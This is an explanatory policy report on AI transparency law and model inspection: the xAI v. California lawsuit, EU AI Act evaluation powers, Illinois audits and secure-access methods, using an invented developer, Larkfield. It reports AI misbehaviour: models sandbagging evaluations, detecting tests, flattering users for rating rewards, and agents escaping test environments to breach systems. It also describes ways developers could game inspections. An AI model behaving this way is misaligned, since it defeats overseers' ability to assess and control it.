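California's AB 2013, which requires a public summary of training data, has no clause allowing redactions. xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now called SpaceXAI, sued the state's Attorney General on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a brief summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. It then asked the federal district court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case. To get the injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win the case.

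On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But he rejected the state's preliminary argument that xAI had no standing to sue, meaning that it faced no real harm from the law. He reasoned that xAI clearly didn't want to disclose any more and that the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it.

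xAI's first claim is that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argues that a model is only as good as its data, and that developers spend heavily to find good data "from sources their competitors are not using". Consumers care how a model performs, it says, so the only people likely to benefit from the summaries are its rivals.

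California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but said xAI hadn't alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". Companies often give courts such details under seal, so xAI could probably have been more specific without telling its rivals anything.

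A stronger version of this claim would rely on when the developer collected its data. Sokhansanj explains that a taking depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably have expected confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before it became law. A developer that collected its data in 2021 had no reason to expect that California would make it publish a summary. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted very general summaries. If the Attorney General accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that it has to reveal anything valuable.

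xAI's second claim is that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, under which a state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. California describes the summaries as factual information about a product, which states have more freedom to require. The judge decided that the law probably regulates commercial speech, since people can use the information to choose between AI systems. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

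This was xAI's best claim. The judge found a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed, because there was little evidence yet on whether the law went further than necessary. But he didn't think xAI was likely to win, and he found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data.

Third, xAI says the law is too vague to obey. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* gives an example from the complaint, in which xAI asks whether a developer can give "the Internet" as a source or must name particular websites. The judge noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. He left open some questions, such as whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else.

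Companies have interpreted similar questions in the EU differently, which gives xAI's vagueness claim some practical support. But the claim is in tension with its property claim. The law doesn't take a trade secret if "the Internet" is a sufficient answer, and if developers must instead name every site, they at least know what the law requires. xAI can argue both claims in the alternative, but a court that accepts one will probably find the other less convincing.

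xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its opening brief, summarised in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that "consumer curiosity" doesn't justify compelled speech and that the judge had merely speculated that California might produce better evidence later. In September it added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

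Several groups support California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed First Amendment standard for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, says that removing certain data from training is probably the best safeguard against a model helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has done so. This is a good argument for disclosing training data to someone, but it does little to support AB 2013, because only one of the law's 12 items, a general question about cleaning the data, might require a developer to disclose that it removed weapons research.

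The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeals court decides, and developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the temporary order, so a ruling for either side wouldn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

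Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could still nullify disclosure rules across the country. That danger comes mainly from the free-speech claim. A developer that can redact its trade secrets under SB 53 would find it hard to argue that the state has taken them, but redaction doesn't address the argument that the state can't make a company publish a transparency report at all.

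### Whether the secrets are worth protecting

xAI's case rests on a general argument for secrecy that other developers could make about their architecture as well as their data. A finished design looks simple, but the developer may have paid for many failures to reach it. Suppose Larkfield tested 40 sources of training data at $200,000 each and kept only six. A rival that gets the list of six avoids $6.8 million of tests that led nowhere. If rivals can always do this, Larkfield has less reason to run the tests in the first place.

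Margoni and King doubt that much of this information qualifies as a trade secret in the EU. Courts in several member states have rejected vague claims, such as a claim to "all company information". A huge collection of public web pages is hard to call secret when anyone in the field could gather it. Margoni and King think the instructions for selecting data are a much better candidate, and the EU's public template doesn't require those. They also doubt that a rival could infer these instructions from the published sources, because many selection methods could produce a similar collection.

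This argument is convincing for Larkfield's filtering rule, because a list of websites doesn't show which pages the rule discarded. But it doesn't fully answer xAI, whose rivals might want the sources themselves. The Trade Secrets Directive also protects information that isn't generally known "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". Larkfield's six sources could each be public while the fact that they work well together remains secret. Margoni and King accept that some specialised collections, such as annotated medical images, can qualify.

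Margoni and King also argue that companies have a reason to claim too much confidentiality, because making a claim costs almost nothing, while anyone who disagrees usually has to go to court, often against a much richer opponent. They want the AI Office or a national authority to rule on each claim, and they rely on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

*CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, decided in February 2025, concerned a credit-scoring company that refused to explain a decision about a customer because its method was a trade secret. The court held that the company must at least give the disputed information to an authority or a court, which would weigh the customer's interests against the company's. In *Antea Polska*, a 2022 case about public contracts, the court held that authorities can't simply accept a bidder's claim that information is secret. Even when the information is secret, they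 must disclose its essential content in neutral form as far as possible.

Neither case was about the AI Act. The credit customer had a legal right of access to her own data, and the losing bidder had a right to challenge the contract. A novelist who suspects that Heron was trained on her books has no equally clear right to see Larkfield's records. Margoni and King derive such a right from the purpose of the public summary, which is to help people enforce their rights. Their reading is reasonable, but no court has adopted it yet.

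In addition to the confidential annexes, Margoni and King want companies to file a separate declaration for each claimed secret. The public would get the names of the main public datasets, lists of websites, and general categories for licensed data. A public register would record the authorities' decisions on secrecy claims without naming the companies. If the register showed that authorities had repeatedly rejected claims over, for example, the dates of data collection, other developers would probably stop making such claims.

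Tiered disclosure addresses the concern about rivals only if the authorities can keep the secrets safe. It also needs officials with the time and expertise to judge the claims, and Margoni and King concede that administrative capacity could become the bottleneck. It is still better than letting each company decide for itself what to withhold. Regulators can check facts they see in confidence, so the public version can be much shorter without requiring everyone to trust the company.

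### Three facts about Heron

The arguments lead to different conclusions for different facts. Heron's parameter count is the simplest case. One trillion is a precise figure that Larkfield could keep secret, so a trade secret claim wouldn't fail for vagueness. However, the figure has little value to a rival, who would learn roughly what Heron costs to run but nothing about how to make a model of that size work well.

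The parameter count reveals more when combined with other numbers. Someone who also knew how many operations Heron took to train could work out how much data Larkfield used. Disclosing the count could also create a security problem. If Larkfield announced, as suggested earlier, that copying the model would take at least ten days at one bit per weight, a thief who knew the count could work out that outgoing data is limited to about 1.2 megabits per second or less.

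Larkfield therefore has a fair case for giving the public no figure and customers only a range, but not for withholding the figure from the AI Office, which needs it to check the computing threshold and the bandwidth limit.

A list of data sources is a harder case because its entries differ widely in value. Most of the entries on Larkfield's list would be names that every competitor already knows, such as Common Crawl. But suppose one is an archive of 30 years of factory repair manuals, licensed from a small publisher, that made Heron unusually good at diagnosing faults in machines. A rival that saw that entry could immediately ask the publisher for a license too.

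The EU's public summary wouldn't reveal that name, but AB 2013 requires the source or owner, so Larkfield would have to decide whether "a publisher of technical manuals" is specific enough. xAI needed to show the judge this sort of fact and didn't. California could fix the problem by adding SB 53's redaction clause to AB 2013 and requiring developers to file the names confidentially with the Attorney General.

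If Larkfield had copied the manuals from the web without a licence, the case for disclosure would be much stronger. To enforce its rights, the publisher would need to know that its manuals were used, and hiding the source from rivals would also hide it from the publisher. A secrecy rule for data sources should therefore depend on whether the owner already knows its data was used.

Larkfield's best trade secret claim is for its reward design, the rules for scoring Heron's answers during reinforcement learning. Suppose that, for programming tasks, 70 percent of the score depends on passing hidden tests and 30 percent on users' ratings, with a heavy penalty if Heron alters the tests. Larkfield found those proportions after months of failed experiments. A competitor couldn't easily infer them from Heron's answers, but could copy them in an afternoon if Larkfield disclosed them.

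A regulator still has good reason to ask about these proportions, because a model that earns 30 percent of its score from users' ratings may learn to tell people that their code is fine when it isn't. The EU's technical file must describe what the developer designed the model to optimise for, so Larkfield can't omit the subject. It could explain in the file that Heron's score combines tests, users' ratings and a penalty for tampering, and let officials read the exact proportions on its premises. It could tell the public that it rewards working code and penalises cheating, which is accurate and would give a rival almost no help.

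### When another government forbids disclosure

A developer may withhold information because its own government forbids disclosure, not only because it prefers to. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not giving foreigners access through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

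Suppose Yulan, an invented company in Shanghai, has signed the Code of Practice and sells European customers access to a model that runs on servers in China. The draft wouldn't stop its customers from using the model. But Yulan must send the AI Office in Brussels a Model Report describing any new technique that makes training much cheaper. If that technique is on China's list, doing so might count as exporting it. The final rules would need to settle whether a confidential report to a foreign regulator is an export.

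Yulan could redact the technique under the exception in Measure 7.7, arguing that national security law requires it. The AI Office might reply that a rule meant to preserve a country's lead in technology is trade policy. The commerce ministry has said that one aim of the rule is to prevent misuse, which would help Yulan's case. Even if Yulan won that argument, the exception belongs to a voluntary code, so the AI Act's duty to give regulators technical documentation would remain.

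Article 78 might make a Chinese licence harder to get, because it lets the Commission pass confidential information to regulators in other countries. Yulan could ask the Commission for a written assurance that it won't share this report. It could also offer to let officials read the sensitive pages in Shanghai, although explaining a controlled technique to foreign visitors might also count as an export. Testing the model through its programming interface would be much easier to arrange, since the draft doesn't restrict that kind of access. A request to copy the weights to a European server would be the hardest to reconcile with the draft.

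In Illinois, Yulan couldn't use the redaction clause to justify cuts required by Chinese law, because the clause covers only those needed to comply with "any federal or State law". Yulan could still redact the technique from published documents as a trade secret, but its auditor would be entitled to whatever the audit reasonably required. An auditor with staff in China might help, if the export rules allowed those staff to see the material and they could finish the work without sending it abroad.

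Yulan could also use the exemption for public technology by publishing the technique in a paper. It could then describe the technique freely to any regulator, but it would permanently lose the trade secret. A company that wants to keep its technique secret should apply for an export licence months before it launches in Europe. If the ministry refuses the licence, Yulan may have to choose between withholding information that the EU requires and keeping the model off the European market.

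Larkfield would face the same choice if the United States restricted exports of algorithmic insights. It should record which government's rules apply to each entry in its register of secrets, so that its lawyers can find conflicts before a regulator sets a deadline.

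## Letting regulators and auditors inspect a model

Every document described so far is Larkfield's own account of Heron. An outsider can check that account only by testing the model or examining the systems and records behind it. EU law gives the European Commission broad powers to do this. Illinois will rely on private auditors from 2028, and US federal inspection depends on what companies volunteer.

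### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act if the information it has already requested isn't sufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, along with a deadline and the fines for refusing.

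Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 explains what access can involve. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Suppose the AI Office doubts Larkfield's claim that Heron can't help amateurs write malware. Under Article 2, it could ask for:

- an account for sending Heron questions through Larkfield's programming interface (API)
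- internal access, which could include the tools Larkfield's researchers use
- the source code and the weights
- the machines that host Heron
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while Heron is working, for example by changing numbers inside the model halfway through an answer to see what happens.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that Larkfield's employees have. It can also ask for more, because under the text access is "not limited to" those levels. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and Larkfield can't impose constraints that materially impede it. A limit of 100 questions a day would probably break that rule. The Commission can also specify how quickly Heron must respond and how many requests it must handle.

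The regulation doesn't specify whether "access to model weights" means receiving a copy or working with the weights on Larkfield's own machines. Larkfield's security depends heavily on the answer, and most of the arguments about the regulation are easier to settle if the Commission decides that the weights stay on Larkfield's machines.

### Who does the inspecting

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It normally finds experts through an open call and can keep a standing list of them, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. To judge an expert's independence, it weighs shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any model developer over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically rules an expert out, so an engineer who consulted for Larkfield's rival Northgate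 last spring could still be appointed to inspect Heron.

Each expert must declare their interests and promise to keep sensitive information confidential. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have suitable security protocols or can use someone else's. The AI Act's duties to protect data and delete it when no longer needed also apply to experts. But the regulation sets no minimum security level, so an expert's defences could be far weaker than those Larkfield promises for its own copies of Heron.

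Larkfield can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert but can't veto the choice. Even if Larkfield proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria, under the regulation the Commission "may" end the appointment but isn't required to.

### How the consultation changed the text

The European Commission published a draft implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to remove access to source code from the draft and to rule out giving model weights to third parties. It argued that regulators were telling developers to guard their weights while demanding that they open them to outsiders, and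 that countries with weaker security or hostile intentions could cite the EU as a precedent for the same demand. BSA also thought that weights give an inspector more power than an assessment needs, since anyone who holds them can fine-tune the model for another purpose.

The Future of Life Institute supported deep access. Its response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), argued that some risks don't show up when an evaluator can only send the model questions. Its example was a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent testing organisation. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing.

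This is a good argument for letting inspectors work with the weights, but a much weaker one for giving them a copy to take away. An inspector who can fine-tune Heron might find that a few examples bring out a skill it seemed to lack, which would suggest that the skill was there all along. BSA accepted "secure execution environments that preserve developer custody". The two groups disagree less about what an inspector needs to do than their recommendations suggest.

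The Commission kept the provision on access to weights and source code but changed several others. The table compares the final text with the draft as the commenters and PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) described it.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of access | No test linking access to the evaluation's purpose | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
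| Developer's logs | Commission may have them disabled and removed | Commission may have them disabled |
| Expert's past contracts | With the developer, over 12 months | With any developer, over at least 12 months |
| Expert's interests | No declaration | Declaration required |
| Objecting to an expert | No formal procedure | Developer may submit reasoned observations |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

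BSA also pointed out that developers often don't own the machines that host their models. If Heron runs in a cloud company's data centre, Larkfield may have no right to let an official in. The final text still refers simply to the infrastructure used for hosting the model, so Larkfield should add an inspection clause to its cloud contracts in advance.

Both sides asked for things they didn't get. BSA wanted the Commission to hold a structured dialogue with the developer before every request for access, but the dialogue remains optional. Uuk wanted the regulation to explicitly cover a version of the model without its safety measures, since the version on sale may not show what the model can do. The final text doesn't do this, although its wording on internal access is probably broad enough to cover such a version. He also wanted the Commission to publish summaries of its findings, which the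 final text doesn't require.

### Switching off the logs

The Commission can require a developer to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this because a developer that saw the tests could adapt the model to them. For example, Larkfield might notice that an inspector was asking about one type of malware and train Heron to refuse those requests before the next session. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and cut their pollution only during those tests.

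CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, objected that logs are also a security control. Disabling them could conflict with the developer's duty under Article 55 to protect a systemic-risk model, and with rules that other regulators enforce. BSA added that without logs a developer can't verify that inspectors used their access only for the stated purpose. If someone stole an inspector's password and used it to copy Heron, Larkfield might have no record of the theft, which would give thieves a reason to wait for an inspection.

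The Commission can use this power only when logging actually threatens the evaluation. An implementing regulation ranks below the Act it implements, so the Commission can't use this one to suspend Article 55. But the regulation doesn't define which logs it covers or require the Commission to keep its own record.

A log of an inspection can record the questions and answers, which reveal what the inspector is testing. It can also record the time, the account and the amount of data leaving the system, which reveal much less about the test but are what a security team needs to spot a theft. If an inspector collects 10,000 questions and answers of 2,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, the total is 80 megabytes. Heron's weights, compressed to one bit each, would be 125 gigabytes, or about 1,500 times as much. Larkfield could notice the difference by counting the bytes leaving through the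 inspector's connection, without reading the questions.

Under BSA's proposal, both sides would agree on a logging protocol, which would let Larkfield stop recording an inspector's questions but keep the byte counter and the cap on outgoing data. The system could also store a full log, encrypted with a key that only the Commission holds, to be opened if either side suspected a theft. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on a higher cap for an inspector who needs to export large amounts of data from inside the model.

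Hiding a test from the developer is only a partial solution, because the model may still detect that it is being tested. Larkfield would also know that an inspection was under way, because the Commission has to send it a formal request.

### The first EU cases

The Commission's first major cases under these powers may concern AI agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

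In October the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So it has not yet used its power to demand access to a model in these cases.

The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption would help a company much less if the model that escaped was already on sale. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

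If the Commission asks for access, an expert could run the same model in a copy of the original test and see whether it tries to get out again. Access to the hosting systems might show how the model reached the internet. The companies' records of the original tests are probably the best evidence, so the Commission would want the companies to preserve those records, whether or not it decides to log its own visits.

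Under Article 5, the Commission could also order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act doesn't give the Commission this power over general-purpose models, and asked it to delete the provision. The Commission kept the provision, so a developer that receives such an order may well challenge it in court.

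### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly assigned inspection to private firms. Larkfield must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with frontier model safety specialists.

Larkfield and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and Larkfield can't make the audit fee depend on the result. The statute doesn't require Larkfield to change auditors periodically, and it doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling Larkfield other services. A firm that earned $400,000 from the audit and $3 million from consulting would have a strong reason to keep Larkfield happy. A court might treat the consulting income as a financial interest, but the text is unclear.

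The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted, but Larkfield can require the auditor to read them on site and can forbid notes or copies. These limits are hard to reconcile with ordinary auditing, in which auditors record the evidence for each conclusion in working papers so that someone else can check it. The legislature seems to have expected auditors to keep such papers, because it exempted auditors' notes and working papers from freedom of information requests if the state receives them. Larkfield could let the auditor write full notes on a computer that stays in a locked room at its offices, and keep the notes there for the next auditor.

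The audit covers only the part of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports and related duties, so it excludes incident reporting, which falls under a different section. Because the standard includes the company's own framework, a company with an undemanding framework can get a clean report. The act refers to "materials" and doesn't mention testing the model. If Larkfield's framework promised that Heron would refuse certain requests, the auditor could argue that sending Heron those requests was reasonably necessary, but Larkfield might offer its own test results instead.

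The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For Larkfield, $1 million is 0.05 percent of yearly revenue, so the company may worry more about the published findings than about the penalty.

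### The White House accord and federal review

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee all three.

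The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

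The auditors may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The companies also set those standards themselves, so six auditors could apply six different ones. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment rather than a fine. But it starts a year sooner than the Illinois law, and under it auditors check whether the controls work, which is a better test than the Illinois law's check of whether a company kept its own promises.

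Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state act if the federal text requires equivalent audits and incident reports and the state has designated it. A voluntary accord is unlikely to qualify, but a federal statute based on it could. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

The federal government can also test models before release, with the companies' consent. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly ran such a test on OpenAI's o1. An unsigned article on Puresource News describes an executive order asking companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for a 30-day government review, but the article alone is weak evidence for the details. A company that expects a bad result can decline any voluntary review. Uuk reports broad agreement among outside evaluators that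 longer access produces more thorough tests, so the length of the review matters too.

### Four ways to give access

An inspector's legal powers matter less if the technical arrangements are poor. The last of the four methods in the table has two versions, one much closer to ready than the other.

| Method | What the inspector can verify | What can leak | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a copy | Nearly anything about how the copy behaves and works inside | The whole model, permanently | Ready now |
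| Working on site | Documents, code, logs and, with suitable tools, the model's inner workings | Whatever inspectors remember | Ready now, but slow |
| Remote queries | How the model answers the questions asked | The inspector's questions | Routine |
| Confidential computing | That an agreed test ran on a particular model and gave a particular result | Anything the test program lets out, or more if someone defeats the chip | Prototypes |
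| Cryptographic proof | That particular weights produced a particular answer | Very little beyond the answer | Research; too slow for large models |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the most demanding proposal for sending regulators a copy of a model. The bill would set up a testing programme at the US Department of Energy and require developers to provide materials on request, which could include the code, training data and weights. A developer that didn't comply couldn't deploy its model.

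With its own copy, the department could test Heron for months, fine-tune it and study its inner workings without Larkfield watching. The department would need 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold Heron's two terabytes of weights, and more memory to run the model. It would also have to confirm that the copy was the model Larkfield sells, perhaps by comparing its answers with those of the public service.

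Larkfield's caps, alarms and access lists don't protect a copy in someone else's building. But the bill puts the copy with an agency that already guards nuclear weapons secrets, which is a better starting point than an independent expert's office.

An inspector at Larkfield's offices can compare the access list with the login records, read the training code and question the people who wrote it. Courts have long used similar arrangements in patent cases, where an expert reads a company's source code on a computer with no internet connection. On-site work protects the model's weights well because nobody can memorise a trillion of them, but an inspector could remember a short secret like the filtering rule.

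At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to read Larkfield's 200,000 lines of code. The inspector will therefore have to choose a sample or bring software to help, and Larkfield should agree in advance how to check that software. Larkfield could also show the inspector a tidier copy of the code than the one it uses. The inspector can rule this out by comparing the code's fingerprint with the one recorded on the training machines.

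Most outside evaluators query the model remotely. According to Uuk, a January 2026 study by Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators typically can't examine a model's weights or internal activity. Remote querying is cheap and reveals few of the developer's secrets.

If an inspector sends 30,000 randomly chosen requests and Heron handles all of them safely, the inspector can be about 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of that kind. This result doesn't apply to other kinds of requests, so the test could miss a backdoor. The developer could also recognise the inspector's account and route its requests to a more cautious model.

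With **confidential computing**, protected hardware can let an inspector test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a system that loads the model, the test program and the questions into a protected area of a computer. The system runs the test there and signs the result together with fingerprints of what it ran. A customer could later check that the model answering their questions is the one that passed. The researchers built a prototype and ran common safety benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

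For Heron, this would settle much of the dispute over logging, because Larkfield could monitor how much data leaves the machine without reading the questions. Both sides must still inspect the test program before it runs, since it could be written to hide pieces of the weights in its results. A dishonest developer could also supply a model that behaves well only during the test, and the inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Open-ended research is harder under this arrangement because the inspector would need new approval for every change to the program.

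A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show, without revealing a model's weights, that those weights produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the developer to one set of weights without disclosing them, and then attaches a proof to each answer. The inspector can check the proof on an ordinary computer and doesn't have to trust any chip.

Producing the proofs takes an enormous amount of computing. In *zkLLM*, from 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang needed a little under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a run of Heron would take about 19 hours, and 30,000 of them would take 66 years on the same hardware. *ZKTorch*, a 2025 system by Chen, Tang and Kang, produced proofs up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system, but that is still far short of what Heron would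 need. Even a perfect proof would show only that the model hadn't been swapped, not that its answer was safe.

A less compute-intensive check against swapping is to repeat some of the calculations, as in the method Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues designed to catch stolen weights. A trusted server could rerun a random one percent of the public service's answers. If Larkfield had sent a tenth of its customers to a different model, checking a few hundred answers would almost certainly reveal it.

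For most evaluations, the Commission could begin with remote queries and move to on-site work if the answers raised doubts. It could run its most sensitive questions in protected hardware. This would satisfy most of Uuk's concerns. Similarly, BSA says the Code of Practice already lets developers choose whether outside evaluators use an API, on-site testing or secure hardware. The Commission should take a copy of the weights only if a developer has obstructed the other methods, and perhaps not even then.

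### Whether regulators can guard what they collect

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. They reached documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their Covid vaccine. Some of the documents later appeared online, and the agency said that someone had altered part of the material first. The companies had to submit the documents, and their own security could not protect the copies the agency held.

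The AI Office could become a more attractive target than any single developer, because if it collected weights from ten developers, one successful operation could yield ten models. A state agency that had decided against spending $10 million to attack Larkfield alone might well reconsider.

CCIA Europe asked for a strong cybersecurity provision covering both the Commission and its experts, with security checks as a strict condition of appointing experts. The final regulation meets part of this request, but it doesn't specify which attackers the Commission or its experts must be able to stop. The Code of Practice requires Larkfield to specify in a Security Goal which attackers its own security must be able to stop.

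Experts who inspect models can also carry secrets out. CCIA Europe warned that the same expert could evaluate several competing developers. The final text doesn't forbid this, but it makes earlier appointments a factor in judging independence. Uuk proposed that experts wait 12 months before working for a developer, partly to discourage them from writing lenient reports in the hope of a job. The Commission didn't adopt the proposal, so an expert could inspect Heron in spring and join Northgate in autumn, although the duty of confidentiality would continue.

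Stricter rules would leave fewer experts available, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked for a developer. Uuk accepted this and suggested allowing experts to come straight from industry until August 2028, with tighter limits on their past ties afterwards. A waiting period after the inspection would also reduce the number of available experts, but by less than a ban on past employment, and it would cover the time when the expert knows the most.

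The best protection is to collect less. After testing Heron, the Commission needs only the questions, the answers and a fingerprint of the version it tested, which in the earlier example come to about 80 megabytes, rather than two terabytes of weights. It might have to repeat a test if Larkfield disputed a fine, and it normally has five years from an infringement to impose one. Larkfield could keep the tested version in its own encrypted storage for that period, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed it.

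The Commission could also write a Security Goal for itself, naming the attackers that its own systems and its experts' systems can withstand, and refuse any material that needs stronger protection. If officials concluded that those systems could stop a criminal syndicate but not a foreign intelligence agency, they would have a clear reason to inspect Heron's weights at Larkfield and leave them there.

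## Testing the defences and reporting a breach

Larkfield's Security Goal commits the company to having an outside team try to steal Heron's weights every year. Appendix 4.5 of the EU Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists this kind of test as one of seven ways a developer can check whether its defences meet its goal.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
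|---|---|---|
| Outside security review | Design mistakes and missing controls | Systems the reviewers don't see |
| Red-teaming (hired attackers) | A route to the weights that works | Routes the team had no time, skill or permission to try |
| Bug bounty (rewards for reporting flaws) | Flaws in systems that face the internet | Flaws deeper in the network or in a supplier's software |
| Staff integrity tests | Who takes a bait, and who reports it | A patient spy, or someone who turns later |
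| Secure channel for outsiders' reports | Problems a stranger happens to find | Flaws the finder would rather sell |
| Intrusion detection | Known attack methods and odd behaviour | An intruder who behaves like an employee |
| Response team | How fast staff can contain an attack | Attacks that set off no alarm |

The Code requires a developer to get outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer judges that for itself. As with the Code's other controls, the developer can substitute a different measure if it justifies the change in its Model Report. The Model Report must also include any available report from an outside security review, as far as confidentiality allows. A company that asked its reviewers for an oral briefing would have no report to include, so the AI Office should ask who reviewed the security as well as requesting the documents.

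### What a failed attack proves

A red team that reaches the weights proves that the defences are too weak, but a failed attempt is only limited evidence that they are strong enough. The Code's glossary describes the outside attackers that every Security Goal must cover as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If Larkfield hires four people for three weeks, it gets 12 person-weeks of effort, less than 5 percent of the about 260 that ten people would put in over six months.

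Repeating the test builds confidence in the defences only slowly. If a full-strength attack has a 30 percent chance of success, four in a row will all fail about 24 percent of the time, so four years of annual tests without a successful attack are consistent with fairly poor defences.

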